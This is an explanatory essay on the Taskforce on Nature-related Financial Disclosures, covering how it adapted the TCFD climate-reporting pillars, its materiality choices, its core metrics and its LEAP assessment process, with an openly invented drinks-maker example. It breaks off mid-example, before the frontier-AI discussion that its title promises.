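# The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures as a test of whether the four-pillar disclosure template can be reused, and what it implies for frontier AI risk

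## The climate template and why nature was a hard case for it

The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) is an international group of business and finance executives that recommends what companies should report about their dealings with nature. It published this voluntary advice as *Recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2023). It took the structure from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which in 2017 asked companies to report on climate change under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

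That borrowing makes TNFD a useful test. If four headings written for climate also work for biodiversity, governments and companies have some reason to reuse them for other risks that need public reporting, and severe risks from the most capable AI models are one candidate. If the headings work badly for biodiversity, it helps to know where they failed.

### What TCFD asked for

In April 2015 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, to look at how the financial sector could take account of climate change. A shortage of information came up repeatedly in the discussions that followed. In December 2015 the FSB set up TCFD, with Michael Bloomberg as chair and 32 members, half of them from finance. After 18 months of work and two public consultations, the group published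 *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017). More than 100 firms declared their support at the launch, according to TCFD.

TCFD named investors, lenders and insurance underwriters as its "primary users" because they bear the financial results of their own decisions. The FSB had left open whether the audience should be wider, but TCFD kept it to those three. Its theory was that when a company reports how climate change could hurt or help it, investors, lenders and insurers adjust the price at which they buy its shares, lend to it or insure it, and capital moves towards companies that are better prepared. Without the information, markets misprice assets, and a sudden correction could destabilise the financial system. TCFD therefore wanted the information in a company's annual financial filings, where the chief financial officer and the audit committee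 would probably review it.

Under the four headings, or pillars, sit eleven recommended disclosures.

| Pillar | What TCFD asked a company to describe |
|---|---|
| Governance | (a) how the board oversees climate risks and opportunities; (b) what management does about them |
| Strategy | (a) the risks and opportunities it has found over the short, medium and long term; (b) their effect on its business and financial planning; (c) how well its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, one of them with warming of 2°C or less |
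| Risk management | (a) how it finds and assesses climate risks; (b) how it manages them; (c) how this work fits into its general risk management |
| Metrics and targets | (a) the measures it uses; (b) its greenhouse gas emissions, from its own operations, from the energy it buys and, if appropriate, from the rest of its value chain; (c) its targets and its progress against them |

Of TCFD's eleven recommended disclosures, only the ones covering the 2°C scenario and emissions figures contain anything specific to climate. The other nine would still make sense if the word "climate" were replaced with another risk, because TCFD built its pillars around how organisations operate in general. This makes the template easy to copy, but anyone applying it to another risk has to find replacements for the two climate-specific disclosures, which contain most of the climate knowledge.

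TCFD applied a materiality test to half of its template. In financial reporting, information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Financial materiality extends that idea to social and environmental matters, so an item belongs in the report if it could affect the company's own prospects. TCFD wanted governance and risk management disclosures from every company, because investors cannot diversify away from climate risk and want to know who is handling it. Companies could leave strategy and metrics out of their filings if the information was immaterial. However, TCFD told companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue in energy, transport, materials and buildings, or food and forestry to consider publishing it elsewhere anyway. About 2,250 of roughly 15,000 organisations in those industries met the threshold, and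 they produced over 90% of the industries' direct and energy-related emissions.

### Why nature is harder

TNFD had to define its terms before it could ask for disclosures. It uses "nature" to mean the whole natural world, including people, and "biodiversity" to mean the variety of living things within species, between species and between ecosystems. An ecosystem service is an ecosystem's contribution to economic or other human activity, such as timber or flood protection. A dependency is something in nature that a company relies on to function. An impact is a positive or negative change in the state of nature that the company causes or helps to cause.

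A company that grows almonds, for example, needs bees to pollinate its trees. Pollination is an ecosystem service, and the company's reliance on it is a dependency. The species of wild bee around the orchard, and the wildflowers that feed them, are part of the local biodiversity. If the company sprays a pesticide that kills bees, the fall in their numbers is an impact. It may reduce the company's own harvest, and it may also reduce a neighbour's cherry crop.

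The climate template first ran into trouble with measurement. Methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases can all be converted into a single unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on how much carbon dioxide would cause the same warming. A company can add up the emissions from its boilers, lorries and factories in that unit, and a reader can compare the total with a competitor's or a national target. Companies had also shared an accounting method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, since 2001. TNFD found no equivalent for nature. When it first surveyed the measures companies already used, it counted more than 3,000, with different definitions for similar things and patchy coverage.

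Better data would solve only part of this problem. TNFD uses five drivers of change in nature (climate change, changes in land and water use, natural resource use, pollution, and invasive species), and describes the state of nature by the extent and condition of ecosystems and the population size and extinction risk of species. The almond grower would measure its pesticide in kilograms, the meadow it ploughed up in hectares and its irrigation water in cubic metres. There is no agreed rate for converting one into another, so investors have no single total to compare.

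Effects on nature also depend on location. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same warming wherever a company emits it, because emissions mix in one atmosphere, but a thousand cubic metres of water matters far more in a drought-prone valley than beside a full river. TNFD therefore tells companies not to add up water use across areas with and without water stress where the separate figures would be material, and one of the three disclosures it added to TCFD's eleven covers locations. This is awkward in reporting that usually uses company-wide totals, and especially so for a food manufacturer that buys its almonds through traders and may not know which orchards they came from. TNFD lets such a company start with averages for a country or sector, but concedes that averages make it hard to tell strong performers from weak ones.

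The remaining difficulty goes back to materiality. The neighbour's lost cherries are a harm that may never appear in the almond grower's accounts. A reader who cares about that harm needs a different filter, impact materiality, under which information matters if the company significantly affects people or the environment, whether or not the effect costs the company money. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes widely used sustainability standards, uses impact materiality. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which incorporated TCFD's disclosures into its own standards, uses financial materiality.

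TNFD recommends the ISSB's definition of materiality as the baseline, lets companies add impact materiality if they need or choose to, and expects them to state which approach they took. It also strongly recommends that every company assess all four kinds of issue (dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities) before deciding what to publish. It argues that a company's impacts on nature tend to become risks to the company, since companies that neglected them have lost permits, faced lawsuits and seen their credit ratings fall. This is persuasive for a mine that pollutes the river below it, but much weaker for one almond grower among hundreds, where nobody can show whose spray killed the bees and nobody charges the grower for the loss. A grower using only the financial baseline could leave the neighbour's loss out of its disclosures and still follow the recommendations.

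Climate reporting has the same gap, since most of the damage from a company's emissions falls on other people. But the single unit closes much of that gap, because investors read tonnes of emissions as a sign of exposure to future carbon prices and campaigners read them as a contribution to warming. Nature has no single figure that serves both purposes.

Climate was not easy either. In 2017 TCFD described gaps in the methods for counting emissions along a value chain and a lack of affordable tools for putting a price on climate effects at a single site. It dropped one emissions measure for investment funds after asset managers and asset owners objected. Floods and heatwaves are also local, so nature differs from climate mostly in degree on place and data. The missing unit and the harm that never reaches the accounts look like deeper problems, and they affect the part of the template that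 was specific to climate.

### Who wrote the nature version, and who paid

TNFD had no parent body like the FSB. It began as an informal working group of 75 members, including companies, financial institutions, governments, regulators and think tanks, which ran from September 2020 to June 2021. The group wrote the work plan and settled seven design principles. One of these called for a focus on impacts and dependencies alongside risks and opportunities, so the widest departure from TCFD was proposed before the taskforce existed. TNFD launched in June 2021 with backing from the G7 finance ministers, and the G20's roadmap for sustainable finance called for recommendations within two years. The taskforce started work in October 2021. It released four public drafts, in March, June and November 2022 and March 2023, and published the final text on 18 September 2023.

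The Taskforce had forty members, all senior executives from banks and investors, other large companies, accounting and consulting firms, stock exchanges and credit rating agencies. Elizabeth Maruma Mrema and David Craig co-chaired it. Scientific and conservation bodies contributed as "knowledge partners", and an international forum of Indigenous organisations took part in a year-long dialogue. By TNFD's own count, more than 35% of the members came from companies that had built TCFD, and one of its stated aims was consistency with TCFD's language and structure. Because people who knew the template well set out to keep it, its survival is weaker evidence of a good fit than if a group of ecologists had arrived at the same four headings independently.

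The money came from seven governments (Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the UK) and other funders such as the Children's Investment Fund Foundation. The UK's environment department, Defra, reports in *TNFD Annual Review 2025* (2025) that the UK contributed £2,626,855 to the design phase, from June 2021 to September 2023. A further £1,675,000 went to FSD Africa, a development agency for financial markets, for a strand of the work called African Voice. Defra later approved another £3 million to encourage companies to adopt the finished recommendations, bringing the UK total to £7,301,855. It ruled out any funding after March 2026.

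### Five tests of portability

Portability is how far the template can be applied to a new kind of risk so that companies can still fill it in, readers can learn something from it, and it affects what companies do. The five tests below, which come from neither taskforce, are one way to judge it. They run roughly from easy to hard, and passing one does not guarantee passing the next, since a company can complete a report that nobody reads.

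1. Structure: can the four pillars be reused? It would count against portability if TNFD had needed to drop a pillar, or if something essential about nature had no place under any of them. Since the pillars describe how almost any company runs, a pass here is worth little.

2. Fit: do the disclosures under the pillars suit the new risk with limited additions? The result would be bad if the new items rivalled the original eleven in number. It would also be bad, and harder to spot, if the borrowed items kept their wording and lost their substance, as when a company has to report metrics and nobody agrees on what to measure.

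3. Completion: can companies fill it in? The evidence against would be companies that had publicly promised to report and, after several years, still left the lines particular to nature blank or vague, above all locations and measured impacts. Gaps in a first report prove less, because both taskforces expected practice to improve with use.

4. Use: do readers learn something that they act on? Portability fails here if investors cannot compare two companies from their reports, or if the reports make no difference to whom they lend to, what they charge or how they vote. The matter was still open in 2025, when the UK's *TNFD Annual Review 2025* recommended that TNFD find out how investors were absorbing the data and whether business practices had changed.

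5. Conduct: do companies behave differently? It would count against the template if companies that report went on buying, building and polluting much as similar companies that do not. A difference in the other direction would need careful handling. Reporting is voluntary, and the companies that volunteer may be the ones that had already decided to change.

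## What TNFD kept, reworded and added

TNFD describes its 14 recommended disclosures as all eleven of TCFD's plus three more, and the ISSB staff paper *Common investor information needs and comparison to the TNFD framework* (2025) gives the same count. That count is correct, but TNFD left few of the eleven unchanged. In the table, "carried over" means TNFD replaced climate with nature and changed little else. "Reworded" means it changed what a company has to report, and "new" means TCFD had no separate item on the subject.

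| TNFD item | Subject | TCFD item | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance A | The board's oversight | Governance (a) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue instead of two |
| Governance B | Management's role | Governance (b) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue instead of two |
| Governance C | Human rights policy and engagement with affected people | None | New | |
| Strategy A | Issues found over the short, medium and long term | Strategy (a) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue instead of two |
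| Strategy B | Effects on the business and its finances | Strategy (b) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue; adds the value chain and transition plans |
| Strategy C | How the strategy holds up in different scenarios | Strategy (c) | Reworded | Drops the 2°C scenario |
| Strategy D | Priority locations | None | New | |
| Risk and impact management A(i) | Finding and assessing issues in the company's own operations | Risk management (a) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue instead of risks alone |
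| Risk and impact management A(ii) | Finding and assessing issues in the value chain | None | New | |
| Risk and impact management B | Managing the issues | Risk management (b) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue instead of risks alone |
| Risk and impact management C | How this work fits into general risk management | Risk management (c) | Carried over | |
| Metrics and targets A | Measures of risk and opportunity | Metrics and targets (a) | Carried over | |
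| Metrics and targets B | Measures of dependencies and impacts | Metrics and targets (b) | Reworded | Replaces greenhouse gas emissions |
| Metrics and targets C | Targets and progress | Metrics and targets (c) | Reworded | Four kinds of issue instead of two |

TNFD kept only two of TCFD's eleven recommended disclosures nearly intact and reworded the other nine. In seven of those, the main change is a longer list of things a company reports on. In the remaining two, on scenarios and emissions, TNFD had to replace climate content.

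### Four kinds of issue instead of two

The first item in each framework is typical of the seven:

| TCFD, 2017 | TNFD, 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Describe the board's oversight of climate-related risks and opportunities." | "Describe the board's oversight of nature-related dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities." |

The two extra words, "dependencies" and "impacts", bring in matters that have no price yet. A brewery that pumps groundwater has a dependency on the aquifer and an impact on the water table, which it lowers. It faces a risk if the local authority might cut its pumping licence, and it has an opportunity if better equipment would lower its water bill. Under TCFD's wording, the board considers only the licence and the bill, while TNFD's wording adds the water table because the taskforce expects such impacts to turn into risks.

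TNFD renamed the third pillar "risk and impact management" for the same reason, but the pillar's last item still covers only how a company's handling of nature-related *risks* feeds into its general risk management. The brewery would have to describe how it finds and manages its effect on the water table, but not whether that work connects to its main risk process.

TNFD expanded the guidance under the items more than the items themselves. Under metrics, TCFD suggested that companies consider reporting whether climate performance affects pay. TNFD moved pay to the item on the board and added indicators such as the number of directors who know about nature and how often the board discusses it. Under Strategy B, it also expects companies to explain how they avoid damage first, then reduce it, and only then restore what they have harmed. TCFD's guidance for all sectors had no such ranking, which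 gives readers a standard for judging a company's plans.

### Replacing the climate content

TCFD's emissions item specified a quantity, so a reader knew which number to look for. TNFD replaced it with an item under which a company discloses whatever metrics it uses to assess and manage its dependencies and impacts. The quantities are in an annex, where emissions are reduced to one unnumbered row that refers companies to ISSB's climate standard, IFRS S2.

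TNFD tries to make up for the lack of a common unit by asking for detail. For each material impact, a company reports what it releases or uses, how much, where, and the rate of change. It also reports a ratio, which for the brewery might be litres of water per litre of beer. Positive and negative impacts are reported separately, without netting. If the brewery drains a wetland in one valley and restores another elsewhere, it reports both. Netting them would require an exchange rate between the two wetlands, and there is no agreed one.

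TNFD also removed TCFD's 2°C ceiling from the item on scenarios, without replacing it. The ceiling had given readers a common reference point, although TCFD did not pick a particular 2°C scenario and two companies could make different assumptions. TNFD's separate guidance offers four default storylines based on two uncertainties: how badly ecosystem services deteriorate, and how closely markets, governments and other forces align. In "Sand in the gears", ecosystems decline fast while politics and finance respond too slowly. In "Ahead of the game", policy moves early although losses are still small. These storylines may help managers think, but they give outsiders little to check a claim of resilience against.

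The closest equivalent to a temperature goal for nature is the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, in which almost 200 governments agreed in December 2022 to halt and reverse nature loss by 2030. It has four goals and 23 targets. TNFD asks companies whether their own targets support the framework. This is a loose test, because a company could cut its pollution in line with one of the 23 while clearing forest against another.

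### The three additions

Governance C has no precedent in TCFD's items or in its guidance for all sectors. A company describes its human rights policies, its dealings with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and other affected people, and how its board and managers oversee both. TNFD's guidance covers the company's procedures for finding and remedying harm, its complaint channels, and any nature-related case against it under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The company also reports how it obtained free, prior and informed consent, meaning a community's agreement before a project goes ahead. It should confirm that the people it engaged agree with its description of them.

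Governance C also covers lobbying. In May 2023 three winners of the Goldman environmental prize and 62 organisations and networks sent TNFD's co-chairs a list of objections. According to Forests & Finance's *Complaint* (2024), lobbying was the only one of these on which the final text changed. Ten campaign groups and coalitions addressed the complaint to the UN Environment Programme, a co-founder of TNFD.

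TNFD's reason for the item is specific to nature. It cites evidence that biodiversity declines about 30% less, and 30% more slowly, on Indigenous lands than elsewhere, so the people who live there have knowledge a company needs. But the item could apply to climate reporting too, since a wind farm or a lithium mine can also displace a community, and TCFD could have asked about that in 2017. EFRAG and TNFD's *TNFD-ESRS Correspondence mapping* (2024) matches TNFD's disclosures to the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), the EU's rules for company reports, which EFRAG drafts. Most of the mapping concerns the environmental standards, but for Governance C it also refers readers to the social and governance ones, which suggests the item is not specific to nature.

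Under Strategy D, a company lists or maps the priority locations where it has assets or activities and, where possible, those in its value chain (its suppliers and customers). A location is a priority if the company has found material issues there or if it is ecologically sensitive, which companies establish through screening. TCFD had no separate item on location, but its guidance suggested describing risks by sector or geography "as appropriate".

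Strategy D covers sensitive places even where the company has found nothing material, but TNFD limits the whole strategy pillar to cases "where such information is material". A company with a warehouse beside a protected marsh could therefore conclude either that it should disclose the site or that it need not. During the consultation, the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI, 2023) warned that companies might define priority locations differently, partly because there was no single, easily accessible source of data. In the final text, TNFD lets each company choose its tools and data and expects it to describe what it chose.

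Risk and impact management A(ii) is the least new of the additions. TCFD had one item on how a company finds and assesses risks. TNFD split it into one item for the company's own operations and another, A(ii), for its value chain, because many of the important effects on nature happen at suppliers. Under A(ii), a company explains which parts of the chain it examined and why, and which data came from suppliers and which it estimated. Because this is a description of method, a chocolate maker could answer in full by explaining that it estimates the effects of its cocoa from national averages, without naming a farm. TNFD was cautious about this item because companies had struggled with value-chain emissions under the climate rules.

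*Get ready for nature reporting*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes all three additions as nature-specific. That seems right only for Strategy D, and even its underlying idea would suit any risk that varies from place to place. The other two additions concern long supply chains and people who bear harm they did not choose, which are common to many risks, including climate.

### Six general requirements

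A company that publicly claims to follow TNFD should also meet six requirements that apply across all four pillars, on top of the general rules in ISSB's standard IFRS S1:

1. Materiality: state which test of materiality it used, and use the same one for all its nature disclosures.
2. Scope: state which operations and parts of the value chain it assessed, ideally as a share of revenue, what it left out and why, and which of the 14 disclosures it has made.
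3. Location: treat place as central to the assessment, and report sites separately where a combined figure would hide something material.
4. Integration: connect nature to climate and to other business reporting, and point out conflicts. A hydroelectric dam, for example, may cut emissions and flood a valley.
5. Time horizons: explain what it means by the short, medium and long term. TCFD had placed this in its guidance on strategy.
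6. Engagement: describe how it consulted Indigenous Peoples, local communities and affected people about their concerns.

The requirements on scope, location and engagement cover much the same ground as the three new disclosures. Place, supply chains and affected people evidently did not each fit inside one pillar, because they affect how a company finds its issues, measures them and plans around them. This is the clearest sign of strain in the borrowed structure, but the strain is mild, since TNFD added requirements that apply across the pillars and did not need a fifth pillar.

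TCFD also had seven cross-cutting principles about the quality of information. One was that disclosures should be comparable across companies in the same sector, industry or portfolio. TNFD aims for comparable metrics, but comparability is not one of its six requirements, and the first of the six makes disclosures harder to compare.

### One test of materiality or two

TNFD keeps ISSB's financial test of materiality as its baseline and lets companies add GRI's impact test, an approach known as double materiality. If a company's regulator defines materiality, the company uses that definition instead. Otherwise, a company following TNFD's advice cannot use the impact test alone.

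The case for this flexibility is mostly legal. In 2023 the EU was bringing in rules that use both the financial and impact tests, while ISSB's new standards used only the financial one. As Slaughter and May point out, a framework that accommodates either can work under both regimes, and each company can choose according to its values, investors and regulator. Requiring the impact test would have put off companies that report only to investors, while excluding it would have left European companies needing a second framework. TNFD also wanted ISSB, GRI and national governments to draw on its work, and a fixed position would have given some of them a reason to refuse. TNFD can also argue that a company which assesses all four kinds of issue, as it strongly recommends, will at least know about the impacts it leaves out.

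The objection is that two reports can look alike and mean different things. Suppose two breweries draw the same amount from the same aquifer, and nearby villagers' wells run dry. One brewery applies only the financial test, judges that the villagers have no claim against it, and leaves the wells out. The other adds the impact test and reports them. A lender comparing the two would think worse of the more candid brewery. Each brewery states which test it used, so the lender knows the tests differ, but still cannot tell what the first brewery left out. A shared metric for water use helps a little, if both breweries judge water use material.

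Some readers have misunderstood which materiality test TNFD applies. Forests & Finance cites explainers by the asset manager Robeco, the accounting firm BDO and a consultancy, all still online in October 2024, that presented TNFD as resting on double materiality. The campaigners blame the term "nature-related risk", which TNFD uses for a risk to the company but many people would take to mean a risk to nature. Forests & Finance openly opposes the taskforce and names only three examples, but all three are firms that advise others on the subject.

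The choice also fits poorly with TNFD's claim of full alignment with Target 15 of the global biodiversity agreement, which calls on governments to ensure that large companies disclose their risks, dependencies and impacts. A company using the financial baseline discloses an impact only if it matters to investors. TNFD partly concedes this by advising companies that aim to meet Target 15 to consider the impact test. The compromise looks defensible for a voluntary framework that needed companies to sign up, but it is weaker as a lasting rule because it lets each company decide whether to report harm to others.

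### From 3,000 metrics to 14

TNFD had counted 3,000 metrics and wanted a manageable set. It followed the example of accounting, where a profit and loss account, a balance sheet and a cash flow statement summarise a company, and of economics, where output, unemployment and inflation do the same for a country. It chose a few leading indicators and arranged the rest around them in layers. The first layer is 14 core global metrics for every company. The second is core metrics for particular sectors, which TNFD was still drafting in 2023. The third is a longer list of additional metrics that a company uses where they suit its circumstances.

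The 14 core metrics all belong to two of the 14 disclosures, Metrics and targets A and B, and the matching number seems to be a coincidence.

| Subject | Core global metrics |
|---|---|
| Use of land, freshwater and sea | Total area the company controls, has disturbed or has restored; area of ecosystem it has converted, conserved or manages sustainably |
| Pollution | Pollutants released to soil; wastewater; solid waste; plastic; air pollutants other than greenhouse gases |
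| Use of resources | Water taken from areas of scarcity; purchases of high-risk natural commodities |
| Risk | Value of assets, liabilities, revenue and expenses vulnerable to changes in policy, markets or technology; the same for physical damage; fines and lawsuits |
| Opportunity | Investment in nature-related opportunities; revenue from products that benefit nature |

The nine metrics in the first three rows measure pressure on nature, in square kilometres, tonnes and cubic metres, but not the resulting changes in the state of nature. TNFD wanted to include those changes, but found no single metric that captured all the relevant ones and no consensus on which metrics to use. It therefore listed ecosystem condition and species extinction risk as placeholders, which companies can skip without explanation. Invasive species, one of the five drivers of change that TNFD recognises, also got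 a placeholder. Its metric is the share of high-risk activities in which a company takes precautions, but TNFD had not yet defined a high-risk activity.

TNFD wrote the word "dependencies" into ten of its 14 disclosures but has no core metric designed to measure one. It calls nine of its core metrics "dependency and impact" metrics, but by its own account all nine relate to the drivers of impact. Measures of the services a company relies on appear only in the additional list, as examples. A grower that depends on bees, for instance, might report the area of crops pollinated. There is a good reason to leave such measures out of the core list, since each service needs its own measure and conditions vary from place to place.

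The five metrics for risk and opportunity look easier to work with because they are all in money, while the other nine have no common unit. But TNFD doesn't prescribe how to convert an ecological change into a financial value, so two breweries could both follow the recommendations and report very different revenue at risk from the same falling water table.

Companies report the core metrics on a "comply or explain" basis, so they must either give a figure or state briefly why not. A company may leave out a metric that is not relevant or material. It may also leave one out because it lacks the method or the data, but should then explain how it will fix the problem. The annex also allows companies to omit commercially sensitive information, a reason the main guidance does not give. PRI supported comply or explain but wanted clearer criteria, a stated link to materiality and advice on gaps in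 the data. It also wanted a figure for commodities bought under certification or sustainable management schemes to move from the additional list to the core, and the final core metric on commodities includes one. The criteria remain generous, since a company could meet the rule with several figures and a page of explanations. TNFD did not expect every company to report all the core metrics at first.

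### Which parts were general

Going by wording alone, nine of TCFD's eleven items were general. Their subjects (who is in charge, what the company has found, how it manages it, what it aims for) applied to nature without difficulty, although TNFD widened seven of them. The other two items depended on facts about climate, an agreed temperature limit and a single unit of measurement. TNFD replaced the limit with storylines. It replaced the unit with nine metrics of pressure, supplemented by sector metrics, placeholders and rules against adding unlike things together. Counting only the three items TNFD added therefore understates its work, most of which went into the detail under the item that had relied on a single unit.

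TCFD's template also made two assumptions that a search for the word "climate" would not reveal. The first was that a view of the company as a whole was usually enough, which is reasonable for greenhouse gases because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Effects on nature depend on where they occur, so TNFD added Strategy D and the requirement on location. The second assumption was that a harm matters only once it affects the company. TNFD loosened this with its longer list of issues and the optional second test, but did not abandon it.

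Comparing the wording does not show whether companies will disclose anything useful under these items. Most of them begin with "describe", so a company could satisfy a governance item with a paragraph about a board committee. Metrics and targets A and B cover the metrics a company uses, so a company that measures very little may have little to disclose beyond its explanations. In a survey of 239 organisations in the summer of 2023, over 86% told TNFD that they could start reporting by 2026. TNFD advised those short of data to start with governance and risk management, the pillars with the least information about nature. A company could follow that advice and call itself a TNFD reporter for years without publishing a location or a measured impact.

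## How a LEAP assessment works, with an example

Before a company can report a location or an impact, it has to find out which rivers, soils and forests its business touches. Few companies have had a reason to keep that information. In 2022, according to TNFD, nearly 70% of companies reporting through CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, did not assess how their value chains affected biodiversity.

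TCFD published no step-by-step process for locating a company's interactions with the climate, and emissions reporting could start without one. A company can estimate the emissions from its own boilers and lorries by multiplying the fuel on its bills by standard factors, wherever the boilers are. Companies have no equivalent of the fuel bill for nature. One nature-related issue can also lead to another. ISSB's staff, in *Identification of nature-related risks and opportunities* (2026), give the example of a company that depends on timber, whose demand may cause deforestation, which may then affect the quality and supply of the water it needs. A company that started from its existing list of risks could easily miss this.

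TNFD developed LEAP (Locate, Evaluate, Assess and Prepare) because companies and investors asked for practical instructions. TNFD's *Guidance on the identification and assessment of nature related issues* describes the process, which more than 200 organisations had tried before TNFD published its recommendations.

LEAP is guidance for a company's internal team of analysts, and the company does not have to publish the assessment. It can follow TNFD's recommendations without using LEAP, for instance because its risk department already has an equivalent process. In that case TNFD suggests using LEAP to check that process for gaps. Either way, the company publishes a description of the process it used under the risk and impact management pillar.

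Organisations that never publish a sustainability report can use LEAP too. In a summary of its last draft, TNFD (2023) listed a family-owned farm and a small private timber mill among the intended users. WWF (2024) turned LEAP's phases into guiding questions for nature-based solutions, projects that work with ecosystems to solve problems such as flooding.

### Scoping and the sixteen components

Before the four phases, the team quickly scans the company's own data and outside sources to form a working hypothesis about which activities probably have material issues. It also settles how much money, staff time and data the company will commit. This scoping limits the work required, but it can also narrow the findings, since the team may never look at an activity it left out at this stage.

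Each phase has four components. The table puts TNFD's questions in plainer words and adds the result a team would normally have at the end of each.

| Component | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Span of the business | What does the company do, and where are its own sites? | A list of sites, activities and value chains |
| L2 Screening | Which of these probably have moderate or high dependencies or impacts? | A shortlist |
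| L3 Contact with nature | Where are the shortlisted activities, and which ecosystems do they touch? | A map |
| L4 Sensitive locations | Which activities are in ecologically sensitive places? | A list of sensitive locations |
| E1 Assets, services and drivers | What does each activity use from nature, and what does it take or release? | An inventory for each place |
| E2 Dependencies and impacts | What does the company rely on there, and what does it change? | A list of dependencies and impacts |
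| E3 Measurement | How large is each dependency, and how severe is each harm? | Figures |
| E4 Impact materiality | Which impacts are material? | The impacts that pass the impact test |
| A1 Risks and opportunities | What could this cost or earn the company? | A list of risks and opportunities |
| A2 Existing controls | What does the company already do about them, and what should it adapt? | Changes to its risk process |
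| A3 Ranking | How large are they, and which come first? | A ranked list |
| A4 Financial materiality | Which are material, so that the company should disclose them? | The risks and opportunities for the report |
| P1 Strategy and resources | What should the company do differently? | Decisions and budgets |
| P2 Targets | What will it aim for, and how will it measure progress? | Targets |
| P3 Reporting | What will it disclose? | The content of the report |
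| P4 Presentation | Where and how will it disclose it? | The place and format |

Screening in L2 depends heavily on the industry. TNFD's *Additional sector guidance Oil and gas* (2024) follows the same components in the same order and devotes most of its pages on Locate to L2. In L4 the team checks all the company's own sites for sensitivity, including those whose activities scored low in L2, but for suppliers and customers it checks only the shortlisted activities.

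The team decides what is material at two points in LEAP. It applies the impact test at E4 and the financial test at A4, which are the two tests of materiality that TNFD allows. LEAP has no component for deciding whether a dependency is material in itself, so a company's reliance on clean water or healthy soil appears in the report mainly through the risk it creates.

Each phase supplies different parts of the final disclosure:

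| Phase | What goes in | Disclosures it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Site lists, purchasing records, maps of ecosystems | Strategy D |
| Evaluate | The locations found, meter readings, ecological surveys, local knowledge | Strategy A and D; Risk and impact management A(i), A(ii) and B; Metrics and targets B |
| Assess | The measured dependencies and impacts, the company's risk register, scenarios | Strategy A, C and D; all of Risk and impact management; Metrics and targets A and B |
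| Prepare | The ranked risks and opportunities, budgets | Governance A, B and C; Strategy B and C; Metrics and targets C |

Of the four pillars, governance is the least connected to LEAP. A team can finish all sixteen components without learning how often its board discusses nature. *Model guidance on nature-related financial disclosures* (2025), which the United Nations' stock exchange initiative (UN SSE) wrote for exchanges and listed companies, refers readers to LEAP for most of the strategy and risk disclosures but to other documents for governance.

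Scenario analysis and engagement with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and other affected people run alongside all four phases. PRI had asked TNFD to widen the Prepare phase to cover dependencies and impacts too. In the final text, the team prepares to *respond* to risks and opportunities and to *report* on all material issues.

### Sensitive, material and priority locations

TNFD's priority locations are material, because the company has found material issues there, or ecologically sensitive, or both. The draft on which PRI commented had six possible criteria for sensitivity, and the final version has five, any one of which is enough:

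- Importance for biodiversity. Analysts often start with the World Database on Protected Areas and with maps of Key Biodiversity Areas, which are sites that matter to the survival of species or ecosystems. The Integrated Biodiversity Assessment Tool (IBAT) combines both.
- High ecosystem integrity, which means that an ecosystem still has most of its natural species, structure and processes. An unlogged forest would count.
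- Rapid decline in ecosystem integrity, such as a grassland that farmers are quickly ploughing up. Satellite images taken a few years apart can reveal this.
- High physical water risk, such as drought, flooding or heavy pollution. The World Resources Institute's Aqueduct atlas grades river basins partly by how much of the available water people already withdraw.
- Importance for ecosystem services, including benefits to Indigenous Peoples and local communities. A mangrove that protects a fishing village from storms would count. Global maps are weakest here, so the team may have to ask the people who live there.

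These sources help with L3 and L4. For L2, many teams use ENCORE, a free database that rates how strongly each type of business activity depends on nature and affects it. It has no data on individual companies' sites, so it can show that brewing uses a lot of water but not whether a particular brewery is short of it.

Two companies with the same kind of factory can therefore have very different priorities. A-Track (2025), a European project on business and biodiversity, gives the example of water purification. A company may be able to rely on it in one place but not in another where the ecosystems that filter the water are badly degraded.

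### An invented drinks maker

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It makes soft drinks at two identical plants, one in a wet river basin and one in a dry basin. It also buys 50,000 tonnes of sugar a year. A farmers' cooperative supplies 30,000 tonnes from fields the company can identify. The other 20,000 tonnes come from a trader, and the company cannot identify the farms that supply it.

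During scoping, the team guesses that water and sugar matter most. Management gives it two analysts for three months, so the team postpones assessing glass bottles until the following year.

In the Locate phase, the team lists the plants, the head office, the lorries and the suppliers (L1). It uses ENCORE's ratings for the industry to shortlist the plants and the sugar farms (L2), plots the two plants and the cooperative's fields on a map (L3), and compares them with data on protected areas and water (L4). Both plants are sensitive, because the dry plant has high water risk and the wet plant is two kilometres from a protected marsh. The cooperative's fields are ordinary farmland and meet none of the five criteria for sensitivity, but the team later learns that soil erosion there is cutting the harvest. This makes the fields material, so they become a priority location even though they are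 not sensitive. The head office is neither sensitive nor material.

### Why the company's total misleads

In the Evaluate phase, the team collects figures for each plant. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose none of the water returns to the river.

| In a normal year | Wet plant | Dry plant | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant draws | 1 million m³ | 1 million m³ | 2 million m³ |
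| Greenhouse gas emissions (CO₂ equivalent) | 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| Water available in the basin | 500 million m³ | 20 million m³ | |
| Water all users draw | 25 million m³ (5%) | 18 million m³ (90%) | |
| Water left in the river | 475 million m³ | 2 million m³ | |
| Revenue | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million |

The two plants' meters show the same water use. But if the dry plant closed, its river would keep 3 million cubic metres a year instead of 2 million, so the plant takes a third of the water that would otherwise remain. The wet plant's share is about 0.2%.

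Now suppose the company moves some production from the wet plant to the dry one, so that the wet plant draws 500,000 cubic metres and the dry plant 1.5 million. The company's total is still 2 million, so a report that gave only the total would show no change. But the water left in the dry basin's river would fall by a quarter, from 2 million to 1.5 million cubic metres.

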